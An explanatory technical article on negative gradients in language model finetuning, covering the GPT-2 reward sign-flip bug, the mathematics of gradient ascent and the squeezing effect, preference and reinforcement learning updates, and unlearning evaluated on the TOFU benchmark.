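# Negative gradients in language model finetuning: what happens when training pushes outputs down instead of up

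## What a negative gradient is and why the usual guarantees do not cover it

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and finetuning is further training that adjusts those probabilities after the model has learned from a large general corpus. Most finetuning raises the probability of text that developers want. A negative gradient is an update that instead lowers the log-probability of a chosen output. (In calculus, "the negative gradient" usually means the ordinary downhill direction, but here it means a step with its sign reversed.) Developers use such updates to remove private or copyrighted text from a model, to steer it away from answers that people rejected, and to penalise failed attempts in reinforcement learning. The chosen output does become less likely, but often the model also starts repeating itself, or good answers lose probability along with bad ones. This happens partly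 because reversed training lacks mathematical guarantees that ordinary training has.

### A flipped sign at OpenAI

A well-known sign error in language model training comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their group at OpenAI was training GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices and gave each continuation $y$ of a passage $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to score well. Optimising a score with no restraint produces nonsense. One such run wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". So the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

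$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over outputs sampled from $\pi$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Then a reorganisation of the code flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this mistake alone usually produces nonsense, but here the KL penalty changed sign too. Training therefore pushed the model towards negative sentiment while keeping its output close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only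 when it had finished. OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account and calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

It is a little puzzling that two flipped signs could leave the penalty working, because reversing all of $R$ gives $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which rewards the model for moving away from natural language. The behaviour that OpenAI describes requires $-r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$. Jai and Writer, in the video script *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, note that OpenAI never published the details, and suggest that one deleted minus sign acted in two places, so that the penalty flipped twice and the reward once. This is a guess, but it would produce the required signs.

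What flipped in this bug was a reward, and reversing a reward is a different operation from reversing the gradient of a text's likelihood. For a fixed reward and penalty, the best attainable model has a closed form, $\pi_{\text{opt}} \propto \rho\, e^{r/\beta}$. Reverse $r$ and it becomes $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$, which is still a perfectly good probability distribution: natural text, reweighted towards whatever the labellers rated lowest. Training had a definite destination, just a terrible one. Reversing the gradient of a text's likelihood takes one particular piece of text and makes the model less likely to produce it, with no indication of what to produce instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, write that the standard objective of this kind "is unbounded below and specifies no learning target". (Reinforcement learning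 contains negative gradients whichever way the reward points, because it pushes down samples that score worse than expected. The bug changed which samples those were.)

### One training step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_V$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

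$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the logits, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by the total so that the probabilities add to one. When one token loses probability, at least one other token must therefore gain it, and no token's probability can reach exactly zero while the logits are finite.

In next-token prediction, the training program takes real text, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token $y$ that actually came next (the target), and computes the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$. The loss is zero when the model was certain of the target, 0.69 when it gave the target even odds, and 4.6 when it gave it one chance in a hundred. For a longer response the losses of the tokens add up. A gradient step then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

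$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number, sets the size of the step.

To see what the step does to the logits, write the loss as $L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and differentiate. The first term contributes $-1$ at the target and nothing elsewhere. The second contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$ again. So

$$\nabla_z L = p - e_y$$

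where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Descent pushes the target's logit up in proportion to $1-p_y$ and every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. The pushes sum to zero, and none of them is larger than 1, a property that *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) credits for the stability of ordinary training.

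Training changes the logits indirectly, by changing the parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows this link exactly in a simplified model that keeps the features $h$ of an input fixed and trains only the final layer $W$, so that $z = Wh$. The update $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(p - e_y)\,h^\top$ then moves the logits for that input in the direction $-(p-e_y)$. In a full network, the same step also moves the logits for other inputs, so a push on one sentence can damage another.

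Reversing the step needs only a change of sign, and the sign can go in either of two places:

$$\theta - (-\eta)\nabla_\theta L \;=\; \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta(-L)$$

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* that gradient descent takes the same steps with a negative learning rate as with a negated loss, and that theorists tend to write the negative rate while working code negates the loss. Computationally, a negative gradient is therefore ordinary descent on $\log p_y$, and the trouble comes from the shape of that function.

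### What descent guarantees

The textbook argument needs two properties of the loss. One is smoothness: the gradient changes no faster than some constant $S$ times the distance that the parameters move. If the learning rate is at most $1/S$, then

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) \le L(\theta_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert^2$$

and every step lowers the loss until the gradient vanishes. The other property is a floor. Cross-entropy never goes below zero, so the total of all the decreases cannot exceed the starting loss, and after any number of steps $T$

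$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2\,L(\theta_0)}{\eta}$$

The right-hand side does not grow with $T$. The gradients must therefore tend to zero, and the updates shrink with them.

The argument does not guarantee the best possible model, or even a good one. To show convergence to the lowest loss, *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that the gradient be sizeable wherever the loss is well above its minimum. This is a strong assumption for a large language model. Even a single smoothness constant is an idealisation, and the argument needs further conditions to cover real training, which uses random batches of data.

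Descent need not converge to a finite point either. When training on one example with one correct token, the loss approaches zero only as the target's logit lead over the other tokens grows without bound. But the push on the target's logit, $1-p_y$, shrinks as its probability $p_y$ approaches 1. If there are just two tokens and training moves their logits directly, then once the target is well ahead, each further unit of lead takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, so the logits keep moving but the probabilities barely change.

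### What ascent loses

Gradient ascent repeats the reversed step on chosen text. The negated loss is as smooth as the original, so a small enough step still lowers the target's probability. But the negated loss has no lower bound, because $-\log p_y$ rises without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero, so nothing caps the sum of squared gradients. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds that the original loss can always be raised further in two ways, by lowering the target's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens until the target's share of the probability collapses.

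The push also gets stronger as the target becomes less likely, when it should get weaker. Ascent lowers the target's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$. This factor is 0.1 when the target has a probability of 0.9, but 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.01 and the target already appears suppressed. In the two-token example, the gap between the logits now widens by nearly the same amount at every step for as long as training lasts, and $-\log p_y$ rises linearly with it. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain gradient ascent out of a comparison of 14 unlearning methods because the objective has no stationary point and the method "does not converge at all".

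Luo and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the prediction error $p - e_y$. In the model with fixed features, each step multiplies the component of the error along a given direction by about $1 - \eta\mu\lambda$, where $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector and $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. With a small positive $\eta$ the factor is below 1 and the error shrinks. With a negative $\eta$ it is above 1 and the error grows, fastest where the curvature is greatest. It cannot grow forever, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The length of $p-e_y$ tops out at $\sqrt{2}$, when the target has no probability left and a single other token has all of it. So the gradient on the logits does not explode. Ascent simply ends up pushing at full strength with nothing left to achieve. (Which token collects the lost probability depends on what the model already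 favoured.)

Even without a guarantee, a short run at a low learning rate can still end somewhere acceptable. In Huang and colleagues' results, plain ascent left the general utility score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 0.633, compared with 0.635 before unlearning. But somebody has to decide when to stop, or add a term that resists the push, and not every term is enough. The KL penalty that kept OpenAI's faulty model fluent gives training on a reversed reward an optimum, but it does not do so for a reversed likelihood. At a single token position, as the target's probability $p_y$ goes to zero and the other tokens keep their original proportions, the penalty rises only to the finite value $-\log(1-\rho_y)$, where $\rho_y$ is the probability the original model gave the target. Meanwhile $\log p_y$ falls without limit, so training can always improve the combined objective by lowering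 $p_y$ further.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by never running ascent. They first train the model by ordinary descent to memorise the unwanted text even better, with a penalty that holds its other predictions in place. Then they step from the original parameters in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{mem}})$$

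The reversal happens once, over a distance set by $\alpha$, after a training run whose loss was bounded below. Too large an $\alpha$ still hurts the model, though reportedly far less than the collapse that gradient ascent can cause.

### Where negative gradients arise

In machine unlearning, a developer wants to remove the influence of some training data, the forget set, and keep the influence of the rest, the retain set. The clean solution is to retrain from scratch without the forget set, which Huang and colleagues estimate would cost millions of dollars for a large model. Gradient ascent on the forget set is a cheaper substitute that raises the loss that training lowered. But a retrained model would still give the forgotten text some probability, because it can guess. In the same Llama 2 experiments, a retrained model scored 0.41 for the overlap between its answers and those in the forget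 set, against 0.99 for the model that had seen them. Ascent should therefore stop somewhere between the original model's probability for the text and zero, but nothing in the objective specifies where.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most widely used method of this type, widens the gap between their log-probabilities, which amounts to a descent step on the preferred response and an ascent step on the rejected one. Ren's derivation shows that a single factor scales both steps and shrinks as the gap grows relative to a frozen reference model. This weakens the updates, but the factor depends on the gap, not on the level of either probability, and the gap can widen while both responses become less likely.

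In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring rule grades them, and each score minus a baseline gives the response's advantage. A response with a positive advantage gets an ordinary training step, scaled by the advantage, and one with a negative advantage gets a negative gradient. Next-token prediction has no such penalty. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites cross-entropy as a reward scheme and finds that wrong tokens receive a reward of exactly zero, so they lose probability only because the target gains it and softmax probabilities must sum to one.

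Reinforcement learning updates that push outputs down can also be unbounded, for a different reason. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt, weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. A clipping rule limits that ratio except when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes runs in which the ratio should have been exactly 1, but rounding differences between two computations of the same probability inflated it on rare tokens. One such token could dominate an update. Gradient norms jumped to between $10^2$ and $10^{11}$, and in one run the training reward of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.59 to 0.01 and never recovered. Capping the negative-advantage term kept the norm below 5. The problem appeared in only a few runs of TinyLoRA, a finetuning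 method in which shared parameters move every module at once, and never in ordinary LoRA finetuning.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Training is on-policy when it uses responses sampled from the current model, and off-policy when another model, a person or an older version of the model wrote them. Ordinary supervised finetuning and gradient ascent on a forget set are off-policy. DPO is usually off-policy too, since it trains on a fixed set of pairs, although on-policy versions exist. GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, are on-policy. The distinction is not quite exact. For example, Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of samples, so the model had already changed by the last pass.

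The push from a negative gradient fades as the target becomes rare in on-policy training, but not in training on a fixed forget set. Each pass through a fixed set includes every text, however unlikely it has become under the model, and gives the target's logit a downward push of $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of the target. In on-policy training, the target is penalised only when the model produces it, which happens with probability $p$. With an advantage of $-1$, the average push from those samples is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ does.

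A loss can also have this property built in. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training, a predecessor of today's methods, to stop language models from repeating themselves. When the paper's baseline model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Unlikelihood training keeps the usual loss on the correct token and adds the term $-\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token with probability $p$. This term falls to a minimum of zero as $p$ falls to zero. Its gradient is that of $\log p$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, so an unlikelihood step is a gradient ascent step scaled by the odds of the unwanted token, and the push on that token's logit is exactly $p$. The table compares the downward push in the three settings.

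| Target's probability $p$ | Loss $-\log p$ | Ascent on fixed text, $1-p$ | Unlikelihood, $p$ | On-policy average, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Welleck and colleagues used the new term in two ways. At the token level, they penalised words that had already appeared earlier in the text, unless the word was the correct next one. At the sequence level, they penalised tokens in repeated phrases within continuations the model had written itself, which makes this an early case of on-policy negative training. Fewer than 1,500 sequence-level updates reduced repetition substantially. Later unlearning work mostly started from the unweighted $\log p$ and then added back a way to limit the push. Negative preference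 optimization (NPO), for example, weakens the push on a response once its probability has fallen far below its probability under the reference model.

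## One negative update, worked through in numbers

When a negative gradient lowers one token's probability, a single other token often gains several times what the target lost, because almost all the remaining tokens lose probability too. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down an unlikely output moves probability to whichever output was already the most likely. This follows from the softmax arithmetic, and a single step on a five-word vocabulary shows it.

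### The ratio of new to old probability

Ren and Sutherland work with the simplified model described earlier, which keeps the features $h$ fixed and trains only the last layer $W$. One ascent step against the target $y$ changes the logits to

$$z_i' = z_i + \eta\,\bigl(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ equals 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. To keep the formulas short, $\eta$ here is positive and already includes the squared length of the feature vector.

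Exponentiating the new logits and dividing by their new sum gives the ratio of new to old probability:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} = \frac{\exp\bigl(\eta\,(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y])\bigr)}{\sum_j p_j \exp\bigl(\eta\,(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y])\bigr)}$$

The numerator is a multiplier for each token. The denominator is the average of those multipliers, weighted by the old probabilities. A token therefore gains probability only if its multiplier is above the average, so its probability can fall even when its logit rises.

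### Pushing down an unlikely word

Suppose a model has to continue "For dinner we had" and knows only five words, with probabilities of 0.70 for *pasta*, 0.15 for *rice*, 0.08 for *soup*, 0.05 for *fish* and 0.02 for *eggs*. Take one ascent step against *eggs* with $\eta = 1$. The logits change by +0.70, +0.15, +0.08, +0.05 and −0.98, so the multipliers are 2.014, 1.162, 1.083, 1.051 and 0.375. Their weighted average is

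$$0.70(2.014) + 0.15(1.162) + 0.08(1.083) + 0.05(1.051) + 0.02(0.375) \approx 1.731$$

Only *pasta* beats it. After the step the five probabilities are about 0.815, 0.101, 0.050, 0.030 and 0.004.

*Eggs* lost 0.016 of its 0.02 probability, but *pasta* gained 0.115. The other 0.099 came from *rice*, *soup* and *fish*, which the update did not target. *Rice* lost a third of its probability in one step. Two more steps against *eggs* raise *pasta* to 0.903 and then 0.957, and leave *rice* with a sixth of its original probability.

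The pattern doesn't depend on the large step size, $\eta = 1$. *Pasta* gains 7.3 times as much as *eggs* loses with this step, and still gains 4.7 times as much with very small ones.

Ren's thesis gives an intuition for this. Besides lowering the logit of *eggs*, training can make the word less likely by raising the other logits. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to another token's logit is $-p_j$, where $p_j$ is that other token's probability, so raising the logit of *pasta* is 14 times as effective as raising that of *fish*. A gradient step moves each logit in proportion to its effect, so *pasta* gets most of the increase. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the same ordering holds in reinforcement learning, where the most likely alternative to a penalised token gets the largest increase in its logit.

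### Pushing down the likeliest word

Applying the same step to *pasta* lowers its logit by 0.30 and raises the others by 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The average multiplier is now 0.852, and every alternative has a multiplier above 1, so every alternative gains. The new probabilities are about 0.608 for *pasta* and 0.204, 0.102, 0.062 and 0.024 for the alternatives. Most people would expect a penalty to work this way.

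The two cases differ because *pasta* has 70% of the probability and so dominates the average logit change. A step against *eggs* raises the logit of *pasta*, which moves the average above the changes for *rice*, *soup* and *fish*. A step against *pasta* lowers its logit, which moves the average below all three.

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, turn this into a general condition. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and this is a different Ren.) For a small ascent step, the probability of any token other than the target changes by

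$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i \Bigl(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Bigr)$$

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws give the same token, so it measures how concentrated the distribution is. In the dinner example it is 0.5218. With *eggs* as the target, *pasta* rises because $0.70 + 0.02$ is more than 0.5218, and *rice* falls because $0.15 + 0.02$ is less. With *pasta* as the target, every other word rises because *pasta*'s own 0.70 already exceeds 0.5218.

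The same push can therefore sharpen or flatten a distribution. Entropy, the usual measure of spread, starts at 0.96 here, falls to 0.68 after the step against *eggs*, and rises to 1.12 after the step against *pasta*. YSS and colleagues tested the prediction in a real model by training SmolLM3-3B on maths problems with only one kind of update at a time. When they kept only the penalties on unlikely tokens (those below the sum of squares), entropy fell. Rewards often improved at first, but the model eventually collapsed into confident, repetitive text. When they kept only the penalties on likely tokens, which avoid the squeeze, entropy rose and the output drifted towards random text.

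A likely target does not stay likely if training keeps pushing it down. *Rice* overtakes *pasta*, the target, on the third step. By the fifth step, *rice* is the only word still gaining probability, and the squeeze has begun again with *rice* as the most likely word.

| Word | Start | *Eggs* pushed once | *Eggs* pushed three times | *Pasta* pushed once | *Pasta* pushed five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
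| *pasta* | 0.700 | 0.815 | 0.957 | 0.608 | 0.041 |
| *rice* | 0.150 | 0.101 | 0.025 | 0.204 | 0.727 |
| *soup* | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.102 | 0.143 |
| *fish* | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| *eggs* | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

### Two guarantees and three trends

Ren and Sutherland prove that such a step always lowers the target's probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other token. Both results follow from the ratio. The target has the smallest exponent, because $p_y - 1$ is negative and every other exponent is positive. The most likely other token has the largest. A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so the target's term is below the average and the most likely other token's term is above it. This holds for a step of any size, as long as the features are fixed, the update is a plain gradient step on one target,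 and the probabilities are for the same context.

They also describe three trends that are not guaranteed to hold. One is that "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer". Part of this always holds. Among the tokens that weren't pushed directly, a more likely token gains a larger percentage of its probability, or loses a smaller one, than a less likely token. In the step against *eggs*, *rice* lost 33% of its probability even though it was the second most likely token, while *soup* lost 37% and *fish* 39%.

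The squeeze is also stronger when the distribution is more peaked. If all five words start at 0.20, a step against *eggs* lowers it to 0.084 and raises each of the others to 0.229, so there is no squeeze. If one token other than the target holds nearly all the probability, all the other tokens lose probability. Pretrained language models are usually much closer to the peaked case, since only a few of their tens of thousands of tokens make sense at a given point in a sentence.

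The last trend is that an unlikely target makes the squeeze worse. A smaller $p_y$ makes the condition above harder for every bystander to meet, and *soup* falls to 0.050 when *eggs* is the target, compared with 0.053 when *rice* is. The favourite does not always gain more from an unlikely target, although Ren and Sutherland's summary says it does. *Pasta* rises to 0.863 after a step against *rice* but only to 0.815 after a step against *eggs*, because *rice* had more probability to lose.

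Ren and Sutherland also ran the simplified model with 50 classes, random weights and a learning rate of −0.5. When every class started near 0.02, the probability lost by the class they pushed down spread evenly over the others. They then used a distribution with high probabilities on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the likeliest, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which started at roughly $10^{-5}$, raised class 11 and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, though they suspect this may be because the feature vectors were longer, which makes the effective step larger.

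These runs take one step each, but Luo and colleagues took repeated steps in a model with three classes. They first trained it towards class 0 for ten epochs, to imitate ordinary finetuning, and then applied a negative learning rate to class 1. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 fell, and the probability of class 0 rose.

### How the change reaches other prompts

So far the step and the measurement have concerned the same context. To follow the effect elsewhere, Ren and Sutherland split the influence of one update into three factors. Let $x_u$ be the context that training updates and $x_o$ another context to observe. To first order,

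$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y)$$

where $\eta$ is now the ordinary learning rate and is negative for ascent. It is easiest to read the product from right to left.

The term $\mathcal{G} = p(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_y$ drives the update. It is the same gradient on the logits as before, computed for the context $x_u$ that the update trains on.

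The matrix $\mathcal{K} = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, compares how the logits in the two contexts depend on the model's parameters. If they depend on the same parameters in similar ways, much of the push carries over. Ren illustrates this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training the network on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changes its predictions for images of a 0.

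The matrix $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\,p(\cdot \mid x_o)^\top$ subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change in the observed context from each logit change. It plays the same role as the denominator in the ratio, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average.

In the model with fixed features, $\mathcal{K}$ reduces to the inner product of the two feature vectors, so the second context's logits change by a scaled copy of the first's. Suppose the model also has to continue "For lunch we had", with probabilities of 0.10 for *pasta*, 0.60 for *rice*, 0.20 for *soup* and 0.05 each for *fish* and *eggs*. Suppose also that the inner product is half the squared length of the dinner prompt's feature vector. The single step against *eggs* at dinner then raises *pasta* at lunch from 0.10 to 0.13, while *rice* stays at 0.60. *Pasta* gains because it was the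 most likely word at dinner, even though it was an unlikely one at lunch.

A longer response involves many such contexts, because the model predicts each token from the prompt and all the tokens before it. The total change at any position is a sum over every position in the response that training pushed down. Ren lists three things that determine how much a squeeze in one context damages predictions in another: how severe the squeeze was, how similar the two contexts are, and how confident the model already was in the second context. The decomposition also explains why a paraphrase may stay probable after unlearning pushes down the original wording, if the gradients for the two point in different directions.

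The formula requires only a small step and bounded gradients. Adding up its effects over many steps also requires the relative influence of one example on the others to stay fairly stable. In the digit network, Ren found that the ranking of influences was mostly steady even though their absolute size changed a lot.

### Adding a push in the other direction

DPO and most reinforcement learning push some responses up while pushing others down. If both steps happen in the same context and have equal size, the logit changes are

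$$\eta\,(p - e_{y^-}) - \eta\,(p - e_{y^+}) = \eta\,(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

where $y^-$ is the token to push down and $y^+$ the token to push up. The squeeze came from the term $\eta p$, which gives the largest boost to the likeliest token, and that term has gone. Push *rice* up and *eggs* down in the dinner example, and *rice* rises from 0.15 to 0.327, *eggs* falls to 0.006 and *pasta* falls to 0.562. *Soup* and *fish* shrink by the same proportion as *pasta*.

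Ren and Sutherland proposed the squeezing effect to explain why DPO can make even preferred answers less likely. But in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues (2024) prove that the preferred answer never loses probability in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where features are fixed and answers are one token long. This is a serious problem for the theory as an account of preference training. Razin and colleagues conclude that a full explanation has to include how the features change during training. When features can change, the preferred answer can lose probability even if it is a single token. The tokens that gain most are then those whose last-layer vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's, whether or not they were likely to begin with.

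Ren and Sutherland accept the cancellation for identical contexts but expect the squeeze to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar. Ren develops this reply in his thesis. Take a preferred answer that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". Both *think* and *don't* follow the same prompt and the same *I*, so at that position the two steps cancel as above. From the next token on, the upward steps apply after "I think" and the downward steps after "I don't". In the model with fixed features, the logits in a context $h^-$ that belongs to the rejected answer change by

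$$\eta\,\lVert h^-\rVert^2\,(p^- - e_{y^-}) - \eta\,\langle h^-, h^+\rangle\,(p^+ - e_{y^+})$$

where $\eta$ is again the plain learning rate and $h^+$ is a context in the preferred answer. The less similar the two feature vectors are, the less the upward step offsets the squeeze. Two answers to one question could easily have similar features for many tokens, though, so the argument shows that cancellation is incomplete without showing how much of the squeeze survives.

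Ren tested the reply with a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, each with a fixed random feature vector, so the model had 16 output distributions, one for each possible preceding token. He drew "positive" and "negative" sequences of equal length, choosing every token uniformly at random, and compared the distributions before and after training. Upward steps alone made them flatter. Paired upward and downward steps of equal strength made them noticeably more peaked, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training.

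The positive and negative sequences came from the same uniform distribution, so the data did not favor any token. The peaks must have come from the training process, which supports Ren's claim that paired updates do more than cancel out. I am less sure that the squeeze fully explains the peaks.

Even if the $\eta p$ terms cancelled at every position, each pair would still raise one random logit and lower another. Nothing counteracts these random changes, so the logits would drift apart and the distributions would sharpen. A run in which every pair shared its context would separate the two causes.

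### What fixed features leave out

In a full network $\mathcal{K}$ is a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it can redirect a push as well as scale it. Ren acknowledges that most of his analysis uses only the matrix's overall size. This matters for the guarantees, because the proof that the likeliest alternative rises assumes that $\mathcal{K}$ only scales. Suppose training can also change the feature vector $h$. The logits then change by a second amount,

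$$\eta\, W W^\top (p - e_y)$$

which depends on how similar the tokens' vectors in the last layer are. If *fish* and *eggs* have similar vectors, a step against *eggs* tends to lower the logit of *fish* too. If *pasta* and *eggs* do, the favourite may gain less than the simplified model predicts, or even lose.

Ren thinks the approximation is reasonable for much finetuning, where a model's internal representations change slowly, but less certain when they change substantially. His experiments used language models with at most about 3 billion parameters. The exact ratios in the dinner example also assume plain gradient steps. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the ratios would not hold even if the features stayed fixed.

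The analysis also covers individual tokens, but people care about whole answers. A squeeze at each position favours the most likely token there, given the text so far. Ren and Sutherland found that during DPO the most likely tokens gained probability while the answers they tracked lost it. But they picked out those tokens one position at a time, along a text the model had not written, and the tokens may not form a sentence when strung together. We therefore can't predict the model's complete answer just from knowing that the distribution at each position has become more peaked.

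We also can't predict a whole training run from one step, because each update changes the probabilities and features that the next one acts on. Whether the squeeze persists has to be measured. Ren points out that a model can become more confident in certain correct answers without getting any better at reasoning, so even a reliable forecast of the probabilities would not be enough to predict whether its reasoning improves.

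## Unlearning by gradient ascent on invented biographies

If gradient descent taught a model some text, gradient ascent on the same text might make the model forget it. Jang and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2022, and ascent became the core of many later unlearning methods. Ascent only loosely reverses training, because descent reached the final model through many steps on mixed data, each with its own gradient, while ascent starts from the final model and uses only the text to be forgotten (the forget set). Researchers hoped it would still produce a model much like one that had never read the text. The best-known test of this uses fictional authors.

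### TOFU and its two measures

In *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a trial batch of 50, most authors had birth years in the 1970s and book titles full of "echoes" and "tides", so for the final set the researchers fixed details such as birthplace and genre in advance. Since the authors are fictitious, finetuning is the model's only source of information about them. Developers can be asked to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The retrained model takes little compute to make, because it is the same base model finetuned on the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language model unlearning.

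One of its two measures, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question $q$ in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} P(\hat a_k\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_k|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the $\hat a_k$ are five wrong answers in the same style, and the exponents correct for length. For example, one question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer is the same sentence with "romance" instead. The formula uses a paraphrase because finetuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. A model that retains information about the author assigns more probability to the right answer and has a low ratio, while a retrained model lacks that information and tends to have a higher one.

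A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the widest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios. Its p-value is the chance of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers call this p-value the forget quality and count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, although such a result shows only that the test didn't detect a difference between the two models.

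The test also gets stricter as the forget set grows, because more data lets it detect smaller differences. With the 40 questions of the 1% task, a gap of 0.30 still passes. The limit is about 0.14 with 200 questions and about 0.11 with 300. A model could therefore be equally close to its retrained counterpart on all three tasks and pass only the smallest.

The other measure, model utility, covers everything the model should keep. Maini and colleagues test the model on three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. For each set, they measure the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single low score can pull it close to zero. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give a utility of 0.08, although their ordinary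 average is 0.71. A utility of zero therefore shows that at least one score has collapsed, but not necessarily all nine.

### A peak at the sixth step

Maini and colleagues tried plain ascent and several alternatives on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. On the 1% task, utility barely changed, but no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, even after ten epochs (passes through the forget set). On the larger tasks, some runs reached high forget quality, but by then the models were unusable. Some models wrote gibberish on all four sets of questions after two epochs. One model, trained by ascent with a term protecting the retain set, answered a question about an author's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

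Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tracked the collapse more closely on Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained for ten epochs with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 32, and averaged over five runs. The 1% task has barely more than one batch of data, so each run takes 10 to 20 steps. Forget quality under plain ascent peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, and adding a retain loss did not move the peak. Some of the older methods passed 0.05 on this task, unlike in Maini and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues tested the model after every step and could catch a brief peak.

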